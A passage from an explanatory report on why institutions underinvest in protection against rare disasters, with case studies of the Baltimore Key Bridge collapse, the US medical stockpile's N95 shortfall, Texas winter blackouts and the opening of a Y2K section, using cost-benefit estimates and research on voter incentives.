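The state was partly aware of the risk. According to the NTSB, Baltimore's harbor safety committee discussed the problem in March 2006. The committee was a forum of pilots, port officials and government agencies, and it had no enforcement power. A state transportation official pointed out that the area's bridges all predated the 1991 guide and so were not subject to it. The Maryland Transportation Authority's representative said the Key Bridge was not designed to withstand a hit from a large ship. The committee returned to the subject for years, with "no outcomes".

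An institution may not know how large a risk is because nobody has to measure it, or it may know and not act. Maryland knew in 2006 that a large ship could bring down the bridge, but it didn't know whether to expect that once in 300 years or once in 30,000, and the right amount to spend depends on which it is. A duty to measure would have fixed the first failure. It is less clear that it would have fixed the second, though a finding that the risk was 30 times the national limit is much harder to record in a committee's minutes and then ignore than a general worry about big ships.

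The case also shows that defenses can be neglected even when ownership is not diffuse. The Coast Guard oversees ship traffic and the Army Corps of Engineers maintains the channel, but the piers had one undisputed owner, which could have paid to protect them on its own.

### Would protection have been worth the money?

Since 2019, the owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge has planned eight large dolphins at a cost of $90 million to $100 million. The NTSB cautions that costs differ from site to site, but suppose similar protection in Baltimore would have cost $100 million and removed nearly all the risk. That is about $4.7 million a year over 50 years at 4% interest.

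The loss it would have prevented has grown. WCBM's *Congressional tour puts spotlight on Key Bridge costs, timeline and funding* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of a replacement has risen from $1.7 billion to about $5.2 billion. Maryland has dropped its original contractor and is splitting the work into four contracts, none of which it had awarded by July 2026. *The Key Bridge rebuild gets a new workspace — and a squishier deadline* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the opening target is still 2030 "for now".

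A 0.29% yearly chance of losing $5.2 billion is an expected loss of about $15 million a year, three times the cost of the protection. The $5.2 billion somewhat overstates the loss, because the new bridge will be taller and have a much wider main span. At the first estimate of $1.7 billion, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and the protection barely pays for itself. But neither figure includes the six deaths or the years of detours for the 34,000 vehicles that used the bridge each day. On these numbers Maryland was underinvesting, though nobody could have known that with much confidence before doing the calculation.

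The state might still have had little financial reason to act. Federal taxpayers are paying for the new bridge, although WCBM reports that a state lawmaker has asked whether Maryland will have to contribute if the price keeps rising. An owner that expects the federal government to replace a fallen bridge has less reason to pay for protecting it, which makes the collapse partly a case of unpriced tail risk. No evidence shows that Maryland officials reasoned this way.

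### The other 68 bridges

The NTSB looked for other bridges in the same position. It counted those that cross waterways used by ocean-going ships, opened before 1996, have piers in the water, are high enough for large ships and have at least 100 such ships a year passing beneath them. It found 72. The owners of only four had done a recent calculation and were reducing the risk or were about to. The NTSB published the names of the other 68, which include the Golden Gate and Brooklyn bridges, and urged their 30 owners to do the calculation.

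A place on the list means a bridge's risk is unknown, not that it is high. The Sunshine Skyway's replacement is on it because it opened before the guide came out, even though engineers designed its artificial islands and dolphins with the 1980 disaster in mind. Still, there is some evidence of a wider problem. The Maritime Executive's *On anniversary of Baltimore bridge collapse study says more hits coming* describes preliminary Johns Hopkins University findings, based on 16 years of Coast Guard data, that another such accident is much more likely than the 1-in-10,000 standard implies.

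By November 2025, the NTSB had heard back about all 68 bridges. Of the 27 owners that replied, some of them on behalf of others, 13 had finished the calculation and 14 were working on it or hiring someone to do it. Eight of the 13, including Florida for the Skyway, found that their bridges were below the limit. The other five each had at least one bridge above it: Maryland, Louisiana, Ohio, the Delaware River Port Authority and the corporation that runs the Seaway International Bridge in New York. Four of these said they would draw up plans to reduce the risk, and the Delaware River Port Authority pointed to rehabilitation work underway on its two bridges.

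The NTSB's request drew a much better response than AASHTO's recommendation had in more than 30 years, even though it was also only a recommendation, like those that Texas power companies ignored before the winter of 2021. The collapse itself most likely explains the difference, along with the embarrassment of appearing on a public list. Owners could have acted sooner. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge commissioned studies in 2019 because of earlier accidents there, although no rule required it to. The Key Bridge had also had an earlier accident, so one is not always enough to prompt action.

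Knowing that a bridge exceeds the limit isn't enough to decide how much its owner should spend. For a critical bridge at twice the limit that would cost $5.2 billion to replace, the expected rebuilding cost is only about $1 million a year, which is too little by itself to justify spending $100 million on dolphins. Speed limits or tugboat escorts for large ships may be better value, and warning systems that stop traffic could save lives even if the bridge falls.

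Maryland now has to make this decision for the Chesapeake Bay Bridge near Annapolis, which the Maryland Transportation Authority also owns. A consultant the authority hired after the Key Bridge collapse found that both spans exceed the limit. The federal government approved the concept for a taller replacement in November 2026 (Zawodny and Gardner, 2026, *Bigger, taller Bay Bridge replacement gets federal green light*), but the state has yet to design it. Drivers will use the old spans for years, and their protection in the meantime depends on a plan that the NTSB can recommend but not order.

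## The US medical stockpile after the 2009 flu pandemic

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies for emergencies that exhaust local supplies. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government distributed 85 million N95 respirators from the stockpile, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. These are close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced them. The stockpile held about 12 million when COVID-19 began, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*.

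In most years, the stockpile's managers compared their stock with what experts recommended and sent the results to Congress, whereas Maryland never calculated the risk to its bridge. The managers knew they were short of many things, so we can learn more from this case about budgets than about ignorance.

### Who decides what to buy

Congress ordered the stockpile's creation in 1999 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and later broadened its mission to other public health emergencies. By law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides what it holds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, ran the stockpile for most of its history. Another part of HHS, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), has run it since 2018.

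*Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the purchasing process. Experts from several agencies ranked products by how critical, versatile, effective, and easy to maintain and use they were. Officials then compared the stock on hand with the recommended quantities and drew up a list of purchases. The process was slow because federal budgeting starts three years ahead. Officials counted the stock in March 2016, finished their review in May 2017, and used it to guide purchases for fiscal year 2019.

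*The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes two sources of money for the stockpile. Congress approves money each year for products sold commercially, such as masks and common antibiotics. A separate fund, Project BioShield, pays for drugs and vaccines that have no commercial market. In 2004 Congress gave BioShield $5.6 billion in advance to cover ten years, which should have protected the fund from yearly budget decisions. But between 2010 and 2013 Congress canceled or moved about $1.85 billion of that money.

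### Why nobody replaced the masks

In 2006 the CDC bought 104 million N95 masks with emergency funding for pandemic flu. After the government had used most of them, a federally backed task force and the safety equipment trade association both recommended replacing them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. The association's members sell masks, but the task force gave the same advice. The newspaper reports that the government used 100 million masks, which may include surgical masks as well as the 85 million N95s.

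By then the stockpile's yearly budget was about to shrink. The table gives Kuiken and Gottron's figures for regular appropriations, in millions of dollars, excluding emergency funds and BioShield.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 2021 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 52 | 77 |
| 2002 (after the anthrax attacks) | 645 | 934 |
| 2010 (flu pandemic) | 596 | 729 |
| 2013 | 478 | 552 |
| 2019 (before COVID-19) | 610 | 639 |
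| 2020 | 705 | 729 |
| 2023 | 965 | 861 |

The stockpile's budget fell by 24% after inflation between 2010 and 2013. GAO gives a higher 2013 figure of $522 million, which would make the fall about 17%. The budget did not return to its 2010 level until the year COVID-19 arrived.

In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested, but the requests were too small. Officials told GAO that the stockpile had to compete with other priorities in HHS and the White House before a request reached Congress. One said that buying every recommended quantity would cost billions of dollars more a year.

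Between 2015 and 2021, HHS committed $4.8 billion to medical products for the stockpile, not counting COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for masks, gowns and other protective equipment. From 2015 to 2019, HHS made no single commitment of more than $1 million for protective equipment.

The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials considered lifesaving drugs more pressing than masks. Hospitals can buy their own masks, but they don't buy smallpox vaccine, and if the government stopped buying it, the manufacturer might stop making it. HHS committed $1.7 billion to four anthrax and smallpox products for which the US government is the main customer.

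Leaving masks to the market is a problem because every hospital wants them at once in a pandemic. Some hospitals built up their own stocks in 2009, but those were expiring five years later. HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* describes hospitals and health authorities facing replacement costs of many millions of dollars.

If an N95 mask costs $1 and lasts five years, keeping 85 million in the federal stockpile would have cost $17 million a year, or about 3% of the stockpile's 2016 appropriation, plus storage. The managers could probably have found that much by buying slightly less of something else, so a tight budget doesn't fully explain why they spent almost nothing on replacing the masks.

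But 85 million masks would not have prevented the shortage. The Fiscal Times reported the health department's estimate that the country would need 3.5 billion N95s in a severe pandemic. At that rate, 85 million would last about nine days. Keeping 3.5 billion in stock would cost $700 million a year, more than the stockpile's entire appropriation before COVID-19. Kuiken and Gottron conclude that demand in 2020 would probably have exceeded supply even if the department had restocked to the earlier level, because the stockpile was only a short-term buffer.

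A nine-day buffer of masks may still have been worth buying. If a severe pandemic comes once in 30 years, the government would spend about $510 million on masks between pandemics, or $6 for each of the 85 million masks in stock when the next one arrived. That seems a good price for a mask that a nurse cannot get anywhere else. Putting drugs first was defensible, but spending almost nothing on masks for five years is much harder to justify.

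### An exercise that came too late

In 2019 HHS rehearsed a flu pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists four stages, from a discussion among HHS staff in January to an exercise with states, cities and companies in August. In the scenario, travelers carried a new virus out of China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. According to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire (2020), the results showed how "underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated" the federal government would be in such a pandemic.

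These judgments predate the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October 2019 and has chapters on funding and resources. The first American COVID-19 cases came about three months later. Because the purchasing process starts three years ahead, a lesson from October 2019 would normally have affected purchases in about 2022, and only an emergency request could have put masks in the warehouses in time.

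HHS had also skipped its yearly stockpile reviews in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It was reorganizing the expert group, and officials told GAO that nobody at ASPR was responsible for making sure the reviews were done. This failure did not cause the mask shortage, because the reviews would have guided purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

By April 8, 2020, the government had used about 90% of the stockpile's protective equipment and was sending out the rest (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*, Associated Press).

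### What happened after COVID-19

Funding then came quickly. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, HHS committed $6.1 billion in relief funds to COVID-19 supplies for the stockpile, about $5.5 billion of it for protective equipment and ventilators. From 2015 to 2020, it had spent about $3.6 billion on all of the stockpile's regular purchases and operations. Because HHS was buying after the disaster had started, it had to compete with hospitals for the same goods, and ASPR delayed some deliveries so that manufacturers could supply the commercial market first.

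Unlike after 2010, the regular budget did not fall back immediately. It reached $965 million in 2023, 18% more than in 2020 after inflation but less than in 2002. HHS estimated that it needed $1.8 billion in 2022 to maintain the stockpile and add new products it had helped develop, but Congress provided $845 million.

If the masks bought in 2020 and 2021 last about as long as the hospital masks of 2009, they expired in 2025 and 2026. The government can extend the expiration dates of some products after testing them. Outsiders can't easily find out how many masks it has discarded or replaced, because the law doesn't require HHS to publish what the stockpile contains.

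The federal government has been handing responsibility for ordinary supplies to the states. After an executive order in March 2025, HHS set up a program to help states, cities and tribes build their own stockpiles. According to ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*, it offers advice, planning tools and exercises. Under this policy, local stockpiles are the main source of products anyone can buy, such as masks, and the federal stockpile concentrates on specialized drugs and vaccines. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) acknowledges that there is "currently no dedicated federal funding" for the local stockpiles, although a 2023 appropriations act created a pilot program to support state ones.

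Local stockpiles can get supplies to hospitals faster, and ASPR points to North Dakota as a state that already has a strong one. But the new policy shifts responsibility for the masks from one underfunded department to dozens of governments, each of which can let its masks expire and hope to borrow from a neighbor. The federal government may not know which ones have done so. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026) describes a GAO finding that two federal grant programs, worth nearly $900 million a year, don't adequately track whether states and localities can respond to an emergency.

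Not all federal stockpiling has shrunk. ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the government put the first supplies into a new reserve of ingredients for antibiotics, painkillers and other common medicines.

### Do voters punish preparedness?

A common explanation for such budgets, which Healy and Malhotra tested, is that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness.

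Their data cover the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Their model was roughly:

vote for the president's party = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote + county effect + year effect

Spending and damage are measured over the three years before each election, in dollars per person on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a county that always votes Republican and always floods. The year effect removes national swings. The remaining variation shows whether a county that received unusually large sums also moved unusually far toward the president's party.

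Votes rose with relief spending. The estimate of b, the effect of relief, was 0.454 (standard error 0.133), or about one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimate of c, the effect of preparedness spending, was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), with a 95% range from about −0.34 to 0.07, so the true effect could easily be zero. A reward for preparedness as large as the one for relief would fall well outside that range, so the results are evidence against a reward that large.

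However, relief money isn't handed out at random. Counties that had supported the president's party got more of it and may have received other favors too. Healy and Malhotra tried to address this by controlling for the previous vote and, in a separate check, for total federal spending, and the result held.

The $15 comes from a different calculation. Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They controlled for earlier damage because a county that has just had a terrible flood tends to receive more protection and would probably have less damage over the next few years anyway. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which works out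 to $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle.

The estimate rises from $7.37 to about $15 when it includes savings in later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and that the projects lose 6% of their value each year. The 6% rate is close to an estimate for the physical capital of American manufacturers, and nobody measured how fast levees or firefighter training lose value.

The evidence that preparedness paid for itself is fairly good, but the estimate of $15 per dollar deserves little weight. The standard error on the 0.105% alone implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The conversion also applies the reduction to damage across the whole country, although about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending that could rise by 1%.

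Healy and Malhotra also didn't study medical stockpiles. They measured damage to property and crops, and the preparedness programs they included were mostly for floods, fires and earthquakes. The only HHS program in the study is an emergency health fund, which they classified as relief.

Later work has cast more doubt on the claim that voters are shortsighted than on the finding about how they vote. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show that even rational voters can react to events outside a politician's control, because such events let them learn how good the politician is. For example, voters can learn more from watching a president deliver flood relief than from a levee that holds. The survey by Gilens and colleagues suggests the same.

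Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence that voters reward preparedness when they notice it. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the shift in presidential vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favorable to Democrats in those counties than elsewhere, though the government had chosen the communities, so other differences could explain the gap. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was credited with reducing the damage.

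### Why stockpiles are especially vulnerable

Medical supplies expire much sooner than a levee wears out. If a government spent $100 million on a levee after a disaster and then nothing for ten years, the levee would keep about 54% of its value at the 6% rate above. If it spent the money on masks with a five-year life, or on anthrax vaccine, which expires after four years, the stock would be worth nothing by then. To maintain a stockpile, officials have to secure new funding repeatedly, including in years when pandemics get little attention.

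The public also can't see the stockpile. HHS keeps the warehouses' locations secret, and replacing masks attracts little publicity. If no pandemic comes, or only a mild one does, the money may look wasted.

Most importantly, cutting a stockpile does no immediate harm. Closing a clinic angers patients within days, but skipping a year's mask purchases saves money at once and leaves a gap that matters only in an emergency. For the same reason, officials are tempted to spend stockpile money on other programs. In April 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS moved $850 million from the stockpile to a program for unaccompanied children. It later replaced the money with pandemic relief funds, which would not have been available in an ordinary year.

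One partial solution is to use the supplies before they expire. The government can pay a supplier to hold extra masks, sell the oldest to hospitals and replace them with new ones. It then pays for storage and management but not for a whole new stock every few years. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this for N95s. HHS had used such contracts for other products but ended all of them in 2017, saying they were not cost-effective or didn't meet its other goals. It began signing new ones during the COVID-19 pandemic.

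Rotation works only if hospitals buy the masks before they expire. If masks last five years, hospitals would have to buy 17 million a year to rotate a stock of 85 million, and 700 million a year, probably far more than they need in normal times, to rotate a stock of 3.5 billion. So rotation could maintain a buffer for the first days of a pandemic, but the country would still need factories that can increase production quickly.

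## The Texas power grid and winter cold, 1989 to today

Winter cold has forced Texas to cut off electricity customers three times, in December 1989, February 2011 and February 2021. At least 210 people died in the 2021 blackout. Power plants froze in all three blackouts, and often the same equipment failed again. After the first two, officials told plant owners how to prevent another but didn't require them to do it.

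Most of Texas has its own grid, with only weak links to the rest of the country. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages that grid and its wholesale market but owns no power plants. When the plants can't meet demand, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect some customers, ideally in turns so that nobody goes without power for long.

### How cold shuts down a power system

Most power plants in the northern United States are inside buildings. Many southern plants have their boilers and turbines in the open so that heat can escape in summer, but this also exposes the pipes to wind in winter.

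Instruments are often the parts of a plant most vulnerable to cold. To measure the water level in a boiler, a plant compares the pressure in two thin tubes of water, called sensing lines. The water in them doesn't flow, so it freezes easily. When it freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that has nothing else wrong with it. In 2011 a 785-megawatt (MW) coal unit stopped because ice in a sensing line made the boiler appear too full.

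Insulation, windbreaks and electric heating cables prevent most of this, but only if someone maintains them. At one plant, hydraulic oil heaters had been unplugged since the summer of 2009, according to the *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards. Wind turbines have different problems. Ice builds up on their blades, and many turbines shut down automatically below a set temperature.

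Natural gas, which fuels about half of ERCOT's generating capacity, is also vulnerable to cold. Gas wells bring up some water, which can freeze and block the flow. Trucks haul away the water that doesn't freeze, and if icy roads stop them, the storage tanks fill up and the well shuts down automatically. As wells fail, pressure falls in the pipelines. To protect the supply to homes that heat with gas, pipeline companies then cut off customers with cheaper "interruptible" contracts. Many of those customers are power plants.

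Gas and electricity failures can therefore make each other worse. When gas-fired power plants run short of fuel, ERCOT has to disconnect more customers, which may cut power to the electric pumps and compressors that keep gas moving. Utilities normally spare hospitals and other critical sites, but in 2011 they generally hadn't identified gas facilities as critical. ERCOT cut off one gas producer, Occidental, which had signed up as a customer that could be disconnected in an emergency.

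Analysts disagree about how much this loop mattered in 2021. Golding, Kumar and Mertens, in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, argue that the bigger disruption to gas began when wells and processing plants lost power. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) attributes 58% of the lost gas production to freezing and other direct effects of the weather, and a little over a fifth to power cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before ERCOT cut off any customers. The loop therefore probably worsened the gas shortage rather than starting it.

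### Advice that nobody had to take

The table compares the three blackouts in ERCOT's area. The 2021 figure for lost capacity is an average over two days and includes plants that were already closed for maintenance, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating capacity lost (MW) | 11,809 | 14,702 | 34,000 |
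| Most demand cut off at once (MW) | 1,710 | 4,900 | 20,000 |
| Duration of the cuts | about 6 hours | about 7 hours | about 70 hours |

After 1989, the state's Public Utility Commission recommended better protection against freezing. The recommendations were not mandatory, and plant owners gradually stopped following them. Of the generating units that had failed in 1989, 43 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of those had problems again. FERC (2011) said in a presentation of the inquiry's findings that the lessons of the 1989 blackout "were not used to prevent outages" in 2011.

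The 2011 inquiry found that no state, regional or federal standard directly required plants to prepare for winter, so each owner decided for itself. It made 26 recommendations for the electricity industry, including regular checks of heating cables and a review of which gas facilities to exempt from blackouts. It also urged states to consider making winter plans mandatory, with penalties. Texas had just passed a law requiring companies to report their emergency procedures and the commission to review them, but the law didn't require companies to protect their equipment from the cold.

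The advice had some effect. ERCOT began visiting 75 to 80 generating units each year to check their preparations, and in later cold spells it lost less capacity to frozen instruments. But when FERC and NERC surveyed plant owners and operators in ERCOT and a neighboring region after the 2021 storm, more than 40% said they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from a later set of guidelines.

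### February 2021

ERCOT's forecasters saw the cold coming more than two weeks ahead. The grid was expected to have almost 50% more capacity than it needed for a normal winter peak, assuming gas plants could get gas. ERCOT also underestimated demand. Its extreme scenario was 67,208 MW, but customers would have used about 76,800 MW if ERCOT hadn't cut power to some of them.

In the early hours of February 15, plants failed faster than ERCOT could reduce demand. When supply falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. If it stays at or below 59.4 for nine minutes, power plants may disconnect to prevent equipment damage. The Texas grid spent more than four minutes in that range. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 MW of generation could have disconnected, perhaps blacking out the entire grid.

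Across the whole storm area, which included parts of neighboring states, the report attributes 44% of the failures at generating units to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with gas. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Within ERCOT, freezing caused about 48% of failures.

Golding and colleagues estimate that nearly 4 million customers, or more than 11 million people, lost power. FERC and NERC put the figure at more than 4.5 million people, some of whom had no electricity for four days. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and medical conditions that the cold made worse. An early count found 111 deaths, and by July the toll had reached 210. Estimates of the economic loss range from $80 billion to $130 billion, though Quartz put it at $155 billion.

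The same storm hit the grids next to Texas, which also had plants that weren't ready for it. But their strong links to states farther east let them import nearly 13,000 MW, and they cut off customers for only a few hours. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW.

### Why high prices didn't buy enough protection

Texas relied on market prices to pay for reliability. Some grids pay plants for being available, but ERCOT's market pays for the electricity they deliver. Texas compensated by letting wholesale prices rise very high during shortages. The price cap was $3,000 per megawatt-hour in 2011, and prices reached it on the worst day of that year's freeze. By 2021 the cap was $9,000. In theory, owners would prepare their plants for winter so they could sell electricity when prices were high.

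This reward was easily large enough to justify simple repairs. A 500 MW plant earns $4.5 million an hour at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. Golding and colleagues use an estimate of $50,000 to $500,000, in 2011 dollars, for winterizing a gas plant, so one such hour would repay the cost many times over.

Many owners probably still fell short partly because they thought their plants were ready. Of the freezing failures, 81% happened at temperatures the unit was supposed to withstand. Nearly all the owners and operators surveyed in ERCOT had declared their winter preparations complete, and about 82% of those had at least one unit freeze anyway. High prices don't lead an owner to fix a weakness it doesn't know about. In its account of Texas electricity deregulation, the Dallas Fed adds that competition lowered prices but that, without a winterization mandate, companies gave little attention to rare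 cold.

Expensive measures are hard to justify for a different reason: the hours that would pay for them are too rare. Heated blades for a new wind turbine can cost $400,000. An average Texas turbine has a capacity of about 2.4 MW, so at 30% output it would earn about $460,000 over 70 hours at the maximum price. That just covers the cost if such a storm is certain to come. If it comes once in 30 years, the blades bring in an average of about $15,000 a year, which is less than 4% interest on the $400,000. A bank is also unlikely to lend against income that may not arrive before the loan is due.

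The reward also shrinks as more owners prepare, because the price reaches $9,000 only when there isn't enough power. Economists don't necessarily see this as a flaw. If the price during a shortage equals the harm a blackout does, owners will stop spending at about the point where further protection would cost more than the blackouts it prevents.

But the $9,000 maximum price was probably far below the harm from each megawatt-hour of lost power. ERCOT withheld roughly 987,000 megawatt-hours in the storm, and dividing $80 billion by that gives about $81,000 per megawatt-hour, nine times the maximum. The storm would have done some of the $80 billion in damage even with the power on, but if the blackouts caused only a quarter of it, the harm per megawatt-hour was still more than twice the maximum price. The tail risk was therefore unpriced, or at least underpriced. Owners of failed plants lost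 sales, and those that had promised power might have had to buy it elsewhere at $9,000, but their customers suffered most of the loss. Raising the limit to $81,000 might not have solved the problem, because a 500 MW plant that had sold its power in advance and then failed for 70 hours would owe about $2.8 billion, more than many owners could pay.

Gas producers had even less reason to prepare, since they don't profit directly from the electricity price. When a well freezes for a week, the gas stays in the ground and the producer can sell it later. Power companies could have given their suppliers a stronger incentive by paying for firm contracts, which oblige a supplier or pipeline to deliver. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel failures had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. These contracts didn't guarantee fuel, but many pipelines met all their firm commitments during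 the storm.

### Was winterization worth the cost?

Golding and colleagues compared the cost of winterization with the expected loss. They valued the missing electricity at $6,733 per megawatt-hour for businesses, based on their lost output, and at $117.60 for households. With an average of 14,000 MW cut off for 70.5 hours, the loss comes to $4.3 billion. If Texas gets such cold once a decade, as they assumed, it should be willing to spend up to $430 million a year to prevent a repeat.

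Their cost estimates are lower. Winterizing new gas and oil wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year statewide. Winterizing equipment for all 162 gas-fired power plants would cost up to $95 million in total, or about $12 million a year over ten years at 4% interest. They rejected heated blades for existing wind turbines as infeasible and suggested cheaper measures such as better coatings and de-icing drones.

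The comparison overstates the benefit of winterization in one way. Texas has had three winter blackouts in 32 years, but the first two were far smaller than the third. The 2011 blackout cut off less than 4% as much electricity as the one in 2021. If a storm like 2021's comes once in 30 years, the expected loss falls to about $143 million a year, compared with a winterization cost of roughly $100 million to $210 million.

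But the $4.3 billion is also much too low. The household figure of $117.60 per megawatt-hour is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to an ordinary electricity price. At that rate, a family that normally used 40 kilowatt-hours a day would have lost less than $5 by spending a day without heat. The figure also leaves out burst pipes and deaths. Insured losses alone were an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion, or $330 million to $670 million a year at one storm every 30 years. If the total loss was $80 billion, winterization would be worth its highest estimated cost if it prevented 8% of the damage. Even with the rarer storm, Texas was very probably underinvesting, and the evidence is stronger than for GPS or the Baltimore bridge.

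### What the new rules require

In 2021 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring power companies to prepare their plants for weather emergencies and submit to inspections. A company whose plants repeatedly fail in bad weather must get an independent assessment, and the Public Utility Commission can order the company to carry out the recommendations.

In October 2021, the Public Utility Commission of Texas gave plants until December 1 to install windbreaks, repair insulation, train staff and try to fix whatever had frozen the previous winter. The rule requires only "best efforts" on some of these, so it doesn't guarantee that a plant will run. The commission now also requires each company's highest-ranking officer to sign its winter declaration. A federal standard that took effect in April 2023 requires plants to have a cold-weather plan. These measures were only recommendations in 1989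 and 2011.

The rules for gas are weaker. The Railroad Commission, a separate state agency, regulates gas production in Texas. Under the 2021 law, it must require winter preparations from facilities that are on an official map of the electricity supply chain and directly serve gas-fired plants, which leaves out other wells and pipelines. The federal standard doesn't apply to gas facilities, so FERC and NERC asked Congress, state legislatures and gas regulators to require winter plans from those facilities. In the meantime, they asked the companies to prepare voluntarily.

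Texas tried to keep power cuts from interrupting the gas supply to power plants. The law required the two commissions to decide together which gas facilities utilities should treat as critical, and only facilities that have prepared for bad weather can qualify. The Railroad Commission also revised its application form. The old form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from asking for protection before the storm.

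### How much have later storms proved?

The five winters after the 2021 storm passed without a repeat. When a cold snap hit Texas around Christmas 2022, ERCOT didn't need rolling blackouts. But Golding (2023), in *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events*, notes that power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold. Golding concludes that the new rules fixed many shortcomings but left some critical gaps.

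Winter Storm Fern was a harder test for the country in early 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Winters After Uri* that the storm pushed the bulk power system "very close to the edge" despite five years of work on winter preparation. That judgment is about the national system, so it is weak evidence about Texas.

Five winters without a blackout are weak evidence that the repairs work. At a rate of three blackouts in 32 winters, the chance of five such winters in a row would be about 60% even without any repairs. Texas also had encouraging results before 2021. Its grid got through cold spells in 2014 and 2018 without a disaster, and ERCOT recorded fewer frozen instruments. But neither spell was as severe as the 2021 storm, when parts of the state stayed below freezing for more than six days.

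Still, the mandatory inspections and repairs are a reason to expect better results than in 2021. Experts interviewed in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell) consider Texas much better prepared. They see the main danger as a long spell of Arctic cold combined with a winter storm, which would raise demand while disrupting plants and fuel supplies. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) describes a national outlook for this winter that warns of pipeline and transmission limits in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England.

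Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, credits solar power and batteries with strengthening the Texas grid, while data centers and population growth push demand up. But solar panels produce nothing at night and most batteries run down within hours, so neither can replace gas plants through several days of Arctic weather.

Texas will also have to decide who pays for more protection. The average household pays about $181 a month for electricity, and residential prices have risen by roughly 30% in five years. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, has promised both a more reliable grid and a freeze on rates, according to *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter* (Radcliffe, 2026). Companies normally pass the cost of winterization on to their customers, so a rate freeze would require another source of funding. Hinojosa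 has not yet published a full plan.

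## The Year 2000 computer problem, where institutions paid

Texas required power plants to prepare for winter only after its third blackout, but in the late 1990s American companies and governments spent about $100 billion fixing the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, before it had caused any disaster. The problem came from computers storing years as two digits. Very little broke on January 1, 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason.

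### A fault with a known date

Early programmers wrote 1965 as "65" because memory was expensive and the year 2000 seemed too distant to matter. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 a year later. A program that sorted bills by date would put one from 2000 before one from 1999. Some chips in pumps and traffic lights measured elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another, so they could get a negative number when the year changed to 00.

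GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) warned that the government might be unable to process tax returns, that disabled veterans' payments might arrive late, and that student loan records might show unpaid loans as paid. John Koskinen, who coordinated the federal repairs, thought the danger went much further. In the Office of International Information Programs' interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said that without the previous two years of work, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3. He also cited Los Angeles County's estimate that about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped.

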